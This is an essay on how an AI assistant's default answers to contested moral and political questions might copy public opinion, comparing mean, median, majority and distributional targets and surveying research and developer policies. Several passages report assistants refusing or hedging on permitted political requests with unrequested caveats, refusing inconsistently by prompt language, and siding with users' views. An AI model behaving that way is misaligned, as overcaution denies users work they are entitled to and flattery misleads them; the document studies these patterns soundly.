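# Copying the average person or the spread of public opinion as an AI's default

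## What a default answer is, and four ways to copy the public

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions for hundreds of millions of people. Some of these questions are contested, meaning that informed people disagree about them because their values differ, not only because some lack facts. Examples include whether it is acceptable to eat meat and whether a country should admit more immigrants. People who ask an assistant such a question often give no hint of the kind of answer they want, and the business that deploys the assistant may have left no instruction either. What the assistant does without this guidance is its default.

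Somebody has to choose that default, and one proposal is to base it on public opinion. An assistant could give the answer of the person in the middle of public opinion, give the answer most people give, or vary its answers between conversations so that each view comes up as often as people hold it. Supporters hope that any of these methods would keep a developer's private opinions out of the reply. All of them need a reference population, the group of people whose opinions the AI copies. The methods can give very different results even when everyone agrees on who those people are and what they think.

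### Silence is a default too

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as overridable starting points, the assistant's "best guess" when neither the user nor the developer has stated a preference. For example, a user can override the default by asking for the vegan case against meat. OpenAI also accepts that its models often work where no moral answer is generally agreed on, and that greater intelligence will not settle the trade-offs. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions do not address. These situations include contested questions, where people disagree about what good judgment would be.

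Having the system decline to answer is also a choice, and companies make it differently. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from six developers. Each scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk, then asked about a topic and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took the user's position, whichever side that was. Google's Gemma took no position with anybody. Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost no one else, and xAI's Grok agreed only with conservatives. All of the systems sided with the user about pineapple on pizza, which Timoneda included as a topic with nothing at stake, so their restraint on abortion was a policy and not an inability to take sides.

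Whether a model answers or declines also depends on things that have nothing to do with the question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss referendum questions to a range of models. Google's Gemini declined 98% of them when the prompt was brief and in German, and 13% when the prompt gave the full background. Grok showed the opposite pattern in French, declining between half and three-quarters of the questions when the prompts were long and under 9% when they were short. Neither pattern looks like a considered position on when an AI should stay out of politics.

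Hedging is a milder form of the same thing. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports how five models from different companies responded when users asked for help with one side of a political issue. Outright refusals were rare, from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 10% for Grok 4.3. Much more often the models helped but added unrequested caveats or counterarguments, which happened 27% of the time for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 42% for Claude Opus 4.7. The paper attributes this to the trainer's "broader stylistic choice about helpfulness". Timoneda counts even a reply that discusses the topic without taking a position as a refusal. That seems too strict, since a fair survey of the arguments leaves a reader better informed than a flat "I can't discuss that". Still, both replies result from somebody's decision about how the system should behave when the user hasn't specified.

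Some of these decisions are written policies and others are by-products of how developers build the model. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. A model that has had only this stage is a base model. In Timoneda's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with another question, about Germany. Developers then teach the model to follow instructions by showing it prompts with good replies. Next, in preference training, human raters compare several replies to the same prompt, and the developers adjust the model to favour the kind of reply the raters preferred. Each time someone uses the model, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling,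 and it means that two people who type the same question can get different answers. A developer can reduce the randomness until the model gives its most likely answer nearly every time.

### One question, four answers

In a constructed example, a hundred people rate how acceptable it is to eat meat, from 0 (never acceptable) to 10 (entirely acceptable). Forty answer 1, fifteen answer 5 and forty-five answer 9. An AI could copy these people in four ways.

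The mean is the sum of all the answers divided by the number of people. Here that is (40 × 1 + 15 × 5 + 45 × 9) ÷ 100, or 5.2, an answer that no one gave.

The median is the middle answer when everyone's answers are put in order. Here the first 40 answers are 1s, the next 15 are 5s and the rest are 9s. The middle falls between the 50th and 51st answers, which are both 5s, so the median is 5. An AI with a median-person default would say 5.

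The majority answer is the one that more than half the people give. No answer in the example has a majority, so a majority default falls back on the most common answer, which is 9. Statisticians call the most common answer the mode, and writers on voting call the rule of choosing it plurality rule.

The full distribution keeps all the answers and their shares. Under a distributional default, the system answers "1" in 40% of conversations, "5" in 15% and "9" in 45%. In effect, it picks one of the hundred people at random for each conversation and repeats that person's answer.

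The first three targets come from aggregation rules, procedures that turn many people's judgments into one collective judgment. The fourth, the distributional default, doesn't produce a collective judgment. But the same model can match either the third target or the fourth, depending on how it samples its answers. Suppose a model had learned exactly the probabilities 40%, 15% and 45% for the three answers. If the developer has it sample answers with those probabilities, users get the distributional default. If the developer reduces the randomness until the model always gives its most likely answer, every user gets 9.

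The phrase "average person" can mean either the mean or the median, which are close together here. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that the median has a democratic property that no other value has: most people do not find it too high, and most people do not find it too low. The table shows this for the meat example, assuming that people find any answer above their own too high and any answer below it too low.

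| Answer the AI gives | People who hold it | People who find it too high | People who find it too low | Total distance from everyone's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 420 |
| 5 (median) | 15 | 40 | 45 | 340 |
| 5.2 (mean) | 0 | 55 | 45 | 342 |
| 9 (most common) | 45 | 55 | 0 | 380 |

An answer of 5 is the only one that fewer than half the people find too high and fewer than half find too low. The mean, 5.2, narrowly fails this test because the fifteen people in the middle and the forty at the bottom all find it too high, a majority of 55. The last column shows that the median also minimises the total distance between the AI's answer and everyone's own. The mean minimises the total of the squared distances, so it gives extra weight to people who are far away. The most common answer minimises the number of people whose own answer differs from the AI's, regardless of distance.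 That number is 55 here, compared with 85 for the median.

People may still be unhappy with 5, since eighty-five of them disagree with it by four points each. The property means only that they would not agree on which way to move it.

Dietrich and List also count the median's resistance to outliers as an advantage. If all forty-five people who said 9 had said 10 instead, the mean would rise to 5.65 and the median would stay at 5. But when the public is divided, the median can move a long way if a few people in the middle change their minds. Suppose eleven of the fifteen people at 5 move to 1, so that 51 people say 1, four say 5 and 45 say 9. The median drops from 5 to 1, and the most common answer flips from 9 to 1 and becomes a true majority, while the mean slips only from 5.2 to 4.76. The distributional default shifts by the same eleven points as opinion, so the AI answers 1 in 51% of conversations,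 5 in 4% and 9 in 45%. A developer who updated a median or majority default from a yearly survey could find the AI reversing itself because about a tenth of the public had moved.

### What kind of question each target needs

Not all four targets work on every question. The mean needs a numerical scale on which distances are meaningful. Dietrich and List give temperature as a good case, because averaging Celsius readings and then converting to Fahrenheit gives the same result as converting first. Earthquake severity is a bad case if the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale is arbitrary, because the average then depends on which scale the experts used.

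Ratings of moral acceptability look more like the earthquake, because the step from 1 to 5 may not be as big as the step from 5 to 9. On the original numbering, the mean opinion is slightly more favourable to meat than the middle answer. If a survey designer had numbered the middle answer 7 instead of 5 and left the other two alone, the mean would be 5.5, which is clearly less favourable than the middle answer, even though nobody's opinion would have changed. The median is the middle answer in both cases.

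The median needs only answers that can be put in order, so it works for answers such as "never", "rarely", "sometimes" and "always" acceptable, which have no meaningful average. The most common answer and the full distribution do not need an order. If the question is whether a donated kidney should go to the sickest patient, the one who has waited longest or the one who would live longest with it, the three answers have no natural order, so there is no median. An AI could still give the most popular answer, or give each answer in proportion to its support.

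The median can be unclear even when a question's answers have an order. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses a hypothetical city that is deciding about car-free streets, where 50% of people want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep things as they are. If a hundred residents were lined up from the most change to the least, the fiftieth would want broad expansion and the fifty-first would want exemptions, so the median falls between two answers. Dietrich and List describe three ways to handle this. The first is to settle in advance on the lower (or the higher) of the two answers, which favours one direction. The second is to accept both answers and anything between them, which leaves the AI without a single answer. The third is to pick between the two at random. The majority default has a similar problem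 in this city. Because exactly 50% is not more than half, it has to fall back on the most common answer.

A real assistant answers in sentences, not numbers, so a developer who wanted any of these defaults would first have to sort possible replies into a fixed list and find out how many people support each. That is feasible for questions that pollsters ask, but no such figures exist for most of what people type into a chat window. Dietrich and List also show that taking the mean or the median on each question separately can produce answers that contradict each other when the questions are linked.

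### Three kinds of pluralism

Most of the vocabulary AI researchers use for these choices comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024). *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* defines three ways a model can be pluralistic, meaning able to represent the range of people's values.

The distributional default can be stated formally as distributional pluralism. A model has this property with respect to a reference population G if, for a given prompt x, it is as likely to give response y as G is. Wu and Bodhwani write the same condition as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, P_H is the share of people who give it, and g is the group whose answers count. They use "approximately equal" partly because P_H is estimated from a survey. In the meat example, the condition requires probabilities of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45.

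Under Overton pluralism, a model gives all the reasonable answers to a question in one response. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about eating meat, the model would explain why some people think it is nearly always wrong, why others think it is fine, and what the people in between think.

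Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to answer faithfully from a particular perspective, such as a Jain's or a utilitarian's, when someone asks for it. Even a perfectly steerable model would need a default for people who don't specify a perspective.

Sorensen and colleagues admit that each kind has weaknesses. A distributionally pluralistic model often gives common opinions even when they are harmful. They suggest first limiting it to reasonable answers, but then whoever sets the limit decides what counts as reasonable. They also note that randomness is unwelcome wherever a model's behaviour needs tight control. An Overton-pluralistic reply has to be long, and if the window is badly drawn, it creates a false balance between a view with wide support and one with almost none. One remedy they mention is to state how much support each answer has, which would bring back the survey shares as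 information for the user. Timoneda's method would count an Overton-pluralistic reply that takes no side as a refusal.

The mean, the median and the majority answer are not pluralistic in any of the three senses. Each gives every user the same single answer, and the reply doesn't show how many people disagreed.

### The average person and the reasonable person

The law has long relied on an imaginary person too. In a negligence case, a jury typically decides whether the defendant took the care that a "reasonable person" would have taken. Reasonableness also governs how long a contract offer stays open and how much a lawyer may charge. If the reasonable person were the average person, the median-person default would have a respected precursor in law.

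Most judges and scholars think otherwise. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 negligence case, a US appeals court held that common practice is usually a good guide to prudence but can never define it, because a whole trade may have been slow to adopt a new safety device. Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court mocked the statistical reading in 2004, writing that a court considering a seventeen-year-old did not have to pretend that the boy was the average American, "a working, married, 35-year-old white female with a high school degree". *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) quotes Breyer in setting out the debate between scholars who think reasonableness is statistical (what people commonly do) and those who think it is prescriptive (what people ought to do). Tobia then investigated which of the two ordinary people have in mind, since they sit on juries.

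The method came from Bear and Knobe, who had found that people's idea of what is "normal" mixes the average with the ideal. In Tobia's first experiment, 48 people gave a reasonable figure for each of 20 quantities, such as calories eaten in a day or books read in a year. For 17 of the 20, the reasonable figure fell between the average and ideal figures that Bear and Knobe had collected for the same items. In the second experiment, 59 people answered the same questions while imagining themselves on a jury, and 18 of the 20 fell in between. The third used 217 people and 13 quantities closer to real legal disputes, with separate groups judging the average, ideal, reasonable and legally reasonable amounts. Eleven of the 13 fell in between, with or without the legal framing. For example, people put the average delay before a criminal trial at 17 weeks, the ideal delay at 7 and the reasonable delay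 at 10.

A reasonable amount seems to depend partly on what people do and partly on what they should do. There is good evidence for this pattern, but weaker evidence for how much each part counts. In the third experiment, without the legal framing, the ideal alone predicted people's answers almost as well as the ideal and the average together, and the average did not reach Tobia's threshold for statistical significance. All the participants also came from a single online platform.

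*The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) tested the result in ten countries by asking 2,351 people about 33 quantities. In nine of the countries, the median reasonable figure was between the median average and the median ideal, or equal to one of them, for at least 85% of the questions. Italians, for example, put the average number of loud events a year on a football field near a quiet neighbourhood at 30, the ideal at 12 and the reasonable number at 20. Americans gave 12, 6 and 10 respectively. The exception was India, where the pattern held for 30% of the questions, about what chance would produce. Indian respondents also gave other odd answers, such as an ideal share of bullied schoolchildren higher than the average share, so the translation or the sample may be at fault. The pattern is also weaker if ties don't count as fitting it. In Lithuania it then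 holds for just under half the questions, which is still above the one in three expected by chance.

Jaeger (2021) found that common practice had a stronger influence. Across four experiments, people's judgments of whether someone had behaved reasonably depended on what others do and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. The test somewhat favoured this result, because its jury instructions defined negligence as a lack of "ordinary care", although real jury instructions often do the same. Law professors' views are closer to Tobia's mixture. In a survey that Tobia and colleagues report, 84% thought that what is ordinary or customary should inform legal judgments of reasonableness, 70% thought that what is good should, and only 40% thought that what is efficient should. In *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (2026), Tobia still reads the evidence as favouring an intermediate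 standard and counting against both cost-benefit analysis and a demanding moral standard.

The public's idea of what is reasonable can differ from the middle of public opinion about what is right. Tobia considered a rival explanation, that people judge what is reasonable by averaging the different ideals people hold and ignoring common practice. A mean or median default does nearly the same thing with opinions about right and wrong, since the hundred people in the meat example rated how acceptable eating meat is, not how often they eat it. If the explanation were correct, reasonable amounts should fall on either side of the ideal about equally often. In all three experiments, they fell on the side of common practice for more than nine items in ten.

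Suppose a user asks an assistant how many meals a week with meat would be reasonable, and the median person in the reference population eats seven but thinks three would be ideal. A default based on a survey of behaviour would recommend seven, while one based on a survey of ideals would recommend three. If Tobia's pattern holds, most people would call about five reasonable, but a developer would learn that figure only by asking them how many would be reasonable.

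## Reasons for letting the public set the answer

To copy public opinion, a developer has to run surveys, choose between the median and the other targets, and keep the figures up to date, so it needs a reason to prefer the result to an answer it writes itself. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, gives three reasons for building an AI that acts on society's combined ethical views: everyone affected should have a say, developers may not want to choose an ethical view themselves, and many people may judge better than one. Baum was considering systems ranging from driverless cars to a superintelligence that could take over the world, but all three reasons also apply to a chat assistant's default.

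### An equal say for everyone

Baum traces the procedural argument to the intuition behind "no taxation without representation". Applied to an assistant's default, it has four steps:

1. An assistant's answers to contested questions affect people.
2. People should have a say in decisions that affect them, and nobody's say should be bigger just because they built the system.
3. A developer that writes its own opinions into the default has a much bigger say than anyone else.
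4. An assistant that copies public opinion gives everybody the same say.

There is some evidence that the answers affect people. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which conversations with a language model changed people's political attitudes, in one case even though nobody intended the model to persuade. The comparison with taxation is loose, though, because users can override a default or switch to a competing assistant.

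The worry about developers is also reasonable, and it covers more than their politics. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among the things OpenAI needs to do. An assistant that avoids a subject to protect its maker's reputation gives the company's interests a weight that its users never agreed to.

It is less clear what having a say should mean. Voting is a fair way to settle matters on which a group has to act together, such as whether a city closes a street to cars, even though somebody will be disappointed. But an assistant doesn't have to give everyone the same answer about eating meat, because it can set out several answers or reason from each user's own values.

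Copying opinion is also an odd way of consulting people, and this seems the weakest of the four steps. A survey that asks how acceptable it is to eat meat records what people think about meat, not what they think an assistant should tell a stranger who asks. Someone who eats meat every day might still want the assistant to explain the vegan case, and a vegan might want it to recommend veganism to everybody. A copying default would use both their opinions without anyone having asked them how the assistant should answer.

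Baum himself replies that society has no single combined ethical view for an AI to copy. Designers have to decide whose views count, how to find out what those people think and how to combine the results, and each decision can change the answer. In the meat example, the developer gets 5 or 9 from the same hundred people, depending on whether it takes the median or the most common answer. Designers can't hand these decisions to the public, because somebody has to decide who takes part in the first vote and how it works. Baum notes that in the United States and other countries, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

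Developers can greatly reduce their own influence, though not to that of an ordinary member of the public. A developer that announces one rule and one survey in advance, then applies them to every question, has much less control over what its assistant says about meat or immigration than a developer that writes each answer. Similarly, people who design an electoral system influence who wins without picking the winner. Most of this protection disappears if the developer looks at the polls before choosing the rule, since it can then choose whichever rule gives the answers it likes.

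### Leaving the ethics to others

Some developers would rather not choose an ethical view. The argument for abstaining depends on three claims: developers are badly placed to choose, people who are badly placed to choose should leave the choice to others, and copying the public leaves it to others.

To support the claim about developers, Baum cites Muehlhauser and Helm, who observed in 2012 that every moral theory devised so far faces serious objections. He also cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that the field has shown little interest in its effects on society. Doubt about which moral theory is right is a reasonable ground for caution, but a lack of interest can be addressed by hiring people who are interested.

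Doubt about moral theories isn't a reason to choose public opinion in particular. If every moral theory faces serious objections, the majority's opinion probably does too, and a cautious developer could instead have the assistant lay out the competing arguments.

Baum's reply that developers cannot avoid making ethical choices is also a stronger objection to the abstention argument than to the procedural one. A fair procedure only requires that developers have as little extra influence as possible, but abstention requires that they have none. A developer that picks a population, a survey question and an aggregation rule has already made ethical choices that greatly affect the answer.

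Baum concludes that these weaknesses strengthen the case for "predetermined" ethical views, which designers choose directly, such as having an AI maximise the welfare of all sentient beings. This goes somewhat further than his argument supports, because he accepts that predetermined views raise many of the same questions, such as whether future generations count. If designers make ethical choices under both approaches, the approaches should be compared by how much they leave to designers, and a published survey rule leaves less.

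### Many judges and one right answer

The wise-crowd argument is about the quality of the answer rather than its fairness. Combining many ethical views might smooth out individual people's errors. Baum compares this to scientists, who may do better when they share their work than when they work in isolation, and to market democracies, which may outperform dictatorships because many people contribute what they know.

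The best-known mathematical support is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, and an odd number of people, n, vote on it. Each person is right with probability p, and each one's chance of being right is independent of everyone else's. The probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every number k greater than n/2, of

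C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n people are right. With three voters who are each right 55% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.55³, or 0.166. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 0.408. The majority is therefore right 57.5% of the time, slightly more often than any one voter. The gain grows quickly with the number of voters, and so does the loss if each voter is right less than half the time.

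| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The theorem supports a majority default over a distributional one. If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, an assistant with a majority default would be right 84% of the time, whereas one with a distributional default would be right only 55% of the time, like any single voter.

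Real publics may not meet the conditions. People's votes aren't independent when they get their opinions from the same sources. Suppose each of the 101 voters repeats what one of three commentators says, each commentator is independently right 55% of the time, and none has more than half the audience. The majority is then right only when at least two commentators are, so its accuracy falls from 84% to 57.5%.

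The bigger difficulty is the requirement that the question have a correct answer. Baum points out that a crowd's ethical views can be "better" only by some standard, and that using the crowd's own view as the standard would make the argument circular. The standard has to come from an ethical view that somebody picked beforehand. The procedural argument rules out picking one, so a developer can't comfortably rely on both arguments at once.

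A developer could consistently believe that moral questions have right answers, admit that it doesn't know them, and trust that people are right more often than wrong. But nobody can check whether people are right that often. We can score voters on how many grams are in an ounce, but we have no agreed answer to score them against on whether eating meat is acceptable. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of a large group of independent voters is probably right if each voter has a 55% chance of being right, and probably wrong if each has a 45% chance. Baum quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that large parts of humanity might have "base or evil preferences", in which case copying them would make an AI worse.

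### A floor that opinion cannot lower

On some factual questions, people do worse than chance. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite surveys by the Gapminder Foundation, which tests public knowledge of global development. The median respondent in high-income countries underestimated the share of the world's children who are vaccinated, overestimated extreme poverty, and got the direction of most ten-year development trends wrong. Because people err in the same direction, surveying more of them doesn't correct the error. Such mistakes also affect opinions about values. Someone who wrongly believes that global poverty is rising may conclude that foreign aid has failed. Kazeev and Phan think it helps somewhat to ask people what they would want if one of their beliefs turned out to be false, but the answers still depend on what people already believe.

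Their alternative is to train every AI to a fixed standard that public opinion can't override. The aim is competence, meaning that the AI understands the world well enough to solve the user's actual problem. It must do so accurately, honestly and lawfully, even when breaking one of these limits would make the answer more useful or more popular. For example, an assistant may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. If no reply satisfies all the limits, the assistant declines.

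Kazeev and Phan choose these four qualities because each can be tested without asking people what they prefer. Forecasting scores measure accuracy, and results, such as whether a business plan produced a business, measure competence. Auditors can test honesty by comparing the confidence a model expresses with the probabilities it has computed internally. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" to mean that officials apply rules predictably and to everyone alike, whether or not the statutes are just.

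They also argue that many majorities hold values that fall below the floor, but their evidence is uneven. They report that roughly nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say it is common to get a job through *wasta*, or personal connections, and that 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. But these people are describing how their societies work, and many of them may hate it. An assistant that copied their moral opinions might well condemn these practices. Stronger evidence is that fewer than half the respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable.

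The figures on hitting children show a similar gap between what people do and what they believe. About 80% of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month, but only about 30% of adults think that physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A default that copied the majority of the world's adults would therefore not recommend it, although one that copied the majority in certain countries would. The reverse is true of the paper's strongest case, attitudes to same-sex relationships. Majorities reject them in countries that together have well over two billion adults.

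The four qualities may also not rule out everything that Kazeev and Phan want them to. An assistant that described same-sex attraction as an illness would fail on accuracy. But an assistant that merely called same-sex relationships immoral, in a country where most people think so, would make no factual error, tell no lie and break no law. Ruling that out takes a further moral commitment, such as equal respect for persons, which has no external test of the kind Kazeev and Phan require.

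One objection the authors consider is that publicly negotiated norms have a legitimacy that principles chosen by experts lack. They answer that a legitimate process can still produce bad results, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They add that in practice, "aligned to aggregate preference" means aligned to whichever people a company paid to rate answers. This second point is an objection to bad sampling and wouldn't apply to a well-run survey.

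Another objection is that the floor is a product of Western Enlightenment culture. Kazeev and Phan agree that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but reply that a statement's accuracy depends on reality, whatever culture first valued accuracy. This reply works better for accuracy than for competence, which depends on the goal. Kazeev and Phan accept that the choice of goal can be a matter of values, such as whether a school should aim at earnings or civic cohesion.

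Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's rival proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Kazeev and Phan object that such an AI might conclude that an idealised humanity would approve of kind lies and start telling them, which their floor would prevent.

The most practical objection is commercial pressure, since users may prefer an assistant that agrees with them. One response is that the companies under this pressure already treat flattery as a defect to fix after training.

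The proposal leaves room for disagreement above the floor. Where people disagree, for example over economic growth and conservation, and no external test favours either side, Kazeev and Phan want the assistant to set out the range of reasonable views, which is called Overton pluralism. They object to reproducing the exact frequency of misogyny in a population, as a distributional default might. Their case against copying the public is therefore strongest on questions with a factual answer. On questions that are contested in the strict sense, they reject copying because they prefer Overton pluralism as a way of representing disagreement.

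### Standards that people agree on

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to adding up preferences at all, even where everyone has the facts right. They start with the best mathematical case for doing so, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences are consistent enough for us to represent them by a number, called a utility, for each possible outcome x. Suppose that the AI's preferences are equally consistent, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved that the AI's utility must then be a weighted sum of everyone's:

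U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Harsanyi later argued that the weights should be equal, because an impartial judge should act as if they were equally likely to be any of the people affected.

One of the paper's objections is that the preferences a developer collects may not be the ones that matter. If most users say they would personally enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories, that result measures their expected enjoyment, not what they think would be right, all things considered. It also leaves out the special claim of the copyright holders, to whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving a veto. Surveys about meat have the same defect if the developer wants to know how an assistant should answer.

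Another objection is that utilities may not be comparable between people. The mean default in the meat example treats the distance between 1 and 5 as the same for everyone, but a vegan's 1 may express a far deeper conviction than a casual meat-eater's 9. The median and majority defaults avoid this problem because they ignore how strongly people feel. The authors also doubt that a powerful developer would ever build a system that served everybody's preferences impartially. They expect the developer's values and commercial interests to take priority.

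They want AI systems to follow standards that the people affected have negotiated, with different standards for different roles. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. In their account, a good assistant helps a person facing a hard choice make an informed decision, while staying agnostic about which option is best. Such an assistant would not present the median opinion on meat as its own answer, though it could report that opinion to a user who asked.

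If people fail to agree on the standards, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could use the ones people would agree to if they negotiated. Where an AI has little effect on outsiders, people who disagree can each use their own system and lose only the benefits of cooperating. Where the effects on others are serious, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope people will at least agree on minimal safety rules. They also think agreeing on principles is much easier than agreeing on one scale for ranking every outcome.

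That last point is persuasive, since people who disagree about abortion can agree that a doctor should describe the procedure accurately. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is weaker, because somebody has to predict what people would agree to, and the prediction depends on who is included and what counts as a reasonable objection. These are much the same decisions that Baum says designers cannot avoid. Real negotiation has the advantage that people consider how the assistant should behave, a question that opinion surveys leave out.

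### What people say they want from an AI

The search for an answer that opposing sides approve of can start without a full negotiation. Stray and colleagues define a politically neutral answer as one that people on opposite sides of an issue approve of as much as possible, and about equally. To make this precise, they first discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer, which they call the point of maximum equal approval, is the one on this frontier with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

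To test the idea, they picked 20 issues on which Americans are divided over values, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue they took ten prompts from real Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to angry, and collected eight replies to each prompt. Five were the default replies of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three: one from each side, and a balanced reply that gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence about trade-offs. They recruited 7,434 Americans through the survey platform Prolific. Each participant gave their position on four issues and rated one reply on each, without knowing which model had written it. The scores below are averages over the 20 issues and run from 0 (everyone strongly disapproves) to 1 (everyone strongly approves).

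| Reply | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced reply was the point of maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. Approval fell by less than 10% on average when people got the balanced reply instead of one that took their side, which makes the commercial objection to Kazeev and Phan look less serious. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on cutting police funding. A few participants disliked balance itself. One wrote that school vouchers have no other side to consider because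 their supporters are simply wrong.

Stray and colleagues didn't test an assistant that copies the public, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how people would rate one. Averaged across the two sides, people rated a reply on their own side 0.745, a reply on the other side 0.475 and the balanced reply 0.685. If a share m of the public holds the majority view, an assistant that defaults to that view would get an average rating of 0.745m + 0.475(1 − m). This is higher than the balanced reply's rating only when m is above about 78%.

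The estimate assumes that people in a small minority would rate replies much as people did on closely divided issues. It also doesn't cover the median-person default, because none of the replies was written to take a middle position. The study included only Americans judging replies to other people's questions. Approval also isn't the same as accuracy, but the difference matters less here because the researchers chose issues that depend on values.

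People outside the United States seem to care more about truth than about having an AI agree with the majority. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries wrote when asked to instruct an AI how to behave. One researcher sorted the replies using a list of values, and a second independently sorted a tenth of them. The two agreed only moderately (0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the paper's percentages are approximate.

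Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by friendliness and care at 23%, and usefulness and politeness at 22% each. About 10% asked for several viewpoints or varied sources. Another 18% objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make up their own minds. The list of values included democracy, but no replies fell under it.

The people who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted facts from sources that groups of experts agree on, some wanted every side of the story, and some wanted the truth even if it was unpopular. An assistant that repeated the majority's opinion would give the second group only one side, and would fail the third group whenever the majority was wrong. These answers are limited, though, because participants wrote only about 40 words each, partway through a longer survey. Nobody asked them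 specifically about contested questions, so many were probably thinking of made-up facts. Kazeev and Phan would add that people who ask for accuracy may still reward agreement when they rate actual replies.

OpenAI has asked the public directly how AI should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which the ideal reply might be a matter of opinion. They ranked four candidate replies to each prompt and explained their rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

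The 80% figure probably overstates how well the Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI notes that the model doing the ranking had already trained on data about human preferences, which likely affected how it interpreted the rules. The company also chose the prompts, and never asked participants whether they supported the rule changes it drew from their answers. Its staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy and product plans, adopting some and setting others aside. They were less willing to change rules that rank higher in OpenAI's hierarchy of instructions. Participants therefore had an advisory role rather than the equal say that the procedural argument calls for, though they did give their views on how an assistant should reply, not just on the topic of the question. OpenAI concedes that where people disagree, no single default will satisfy everyone.

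### What developers have committed to

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic presents its rules as a copy of public opinion. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the February 2025 version of the Model Spec included the default "Assume an objective point of view". The rules in force during the public consultation also required the model to generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum.

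OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". On a contested question, this value favours explaining the alternatives over giving the user a collective verdict. OpenAI has also added a default about following relevant social norms, which gives public practice some influence. The assistant must still work out which norms are relevant, and in a divided country each side may have its own.

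Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. If that is right, the objective default probably survives in some form. Contested questions are among the most difficult cases, and his main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Anthropic's approach is nearly the opposite of abstention. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the constitution as the company's own vision of Claude's values and behaviour. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and explains its reasons in the text because it thinks models learn better from reasons than from instructions alone. The company also acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

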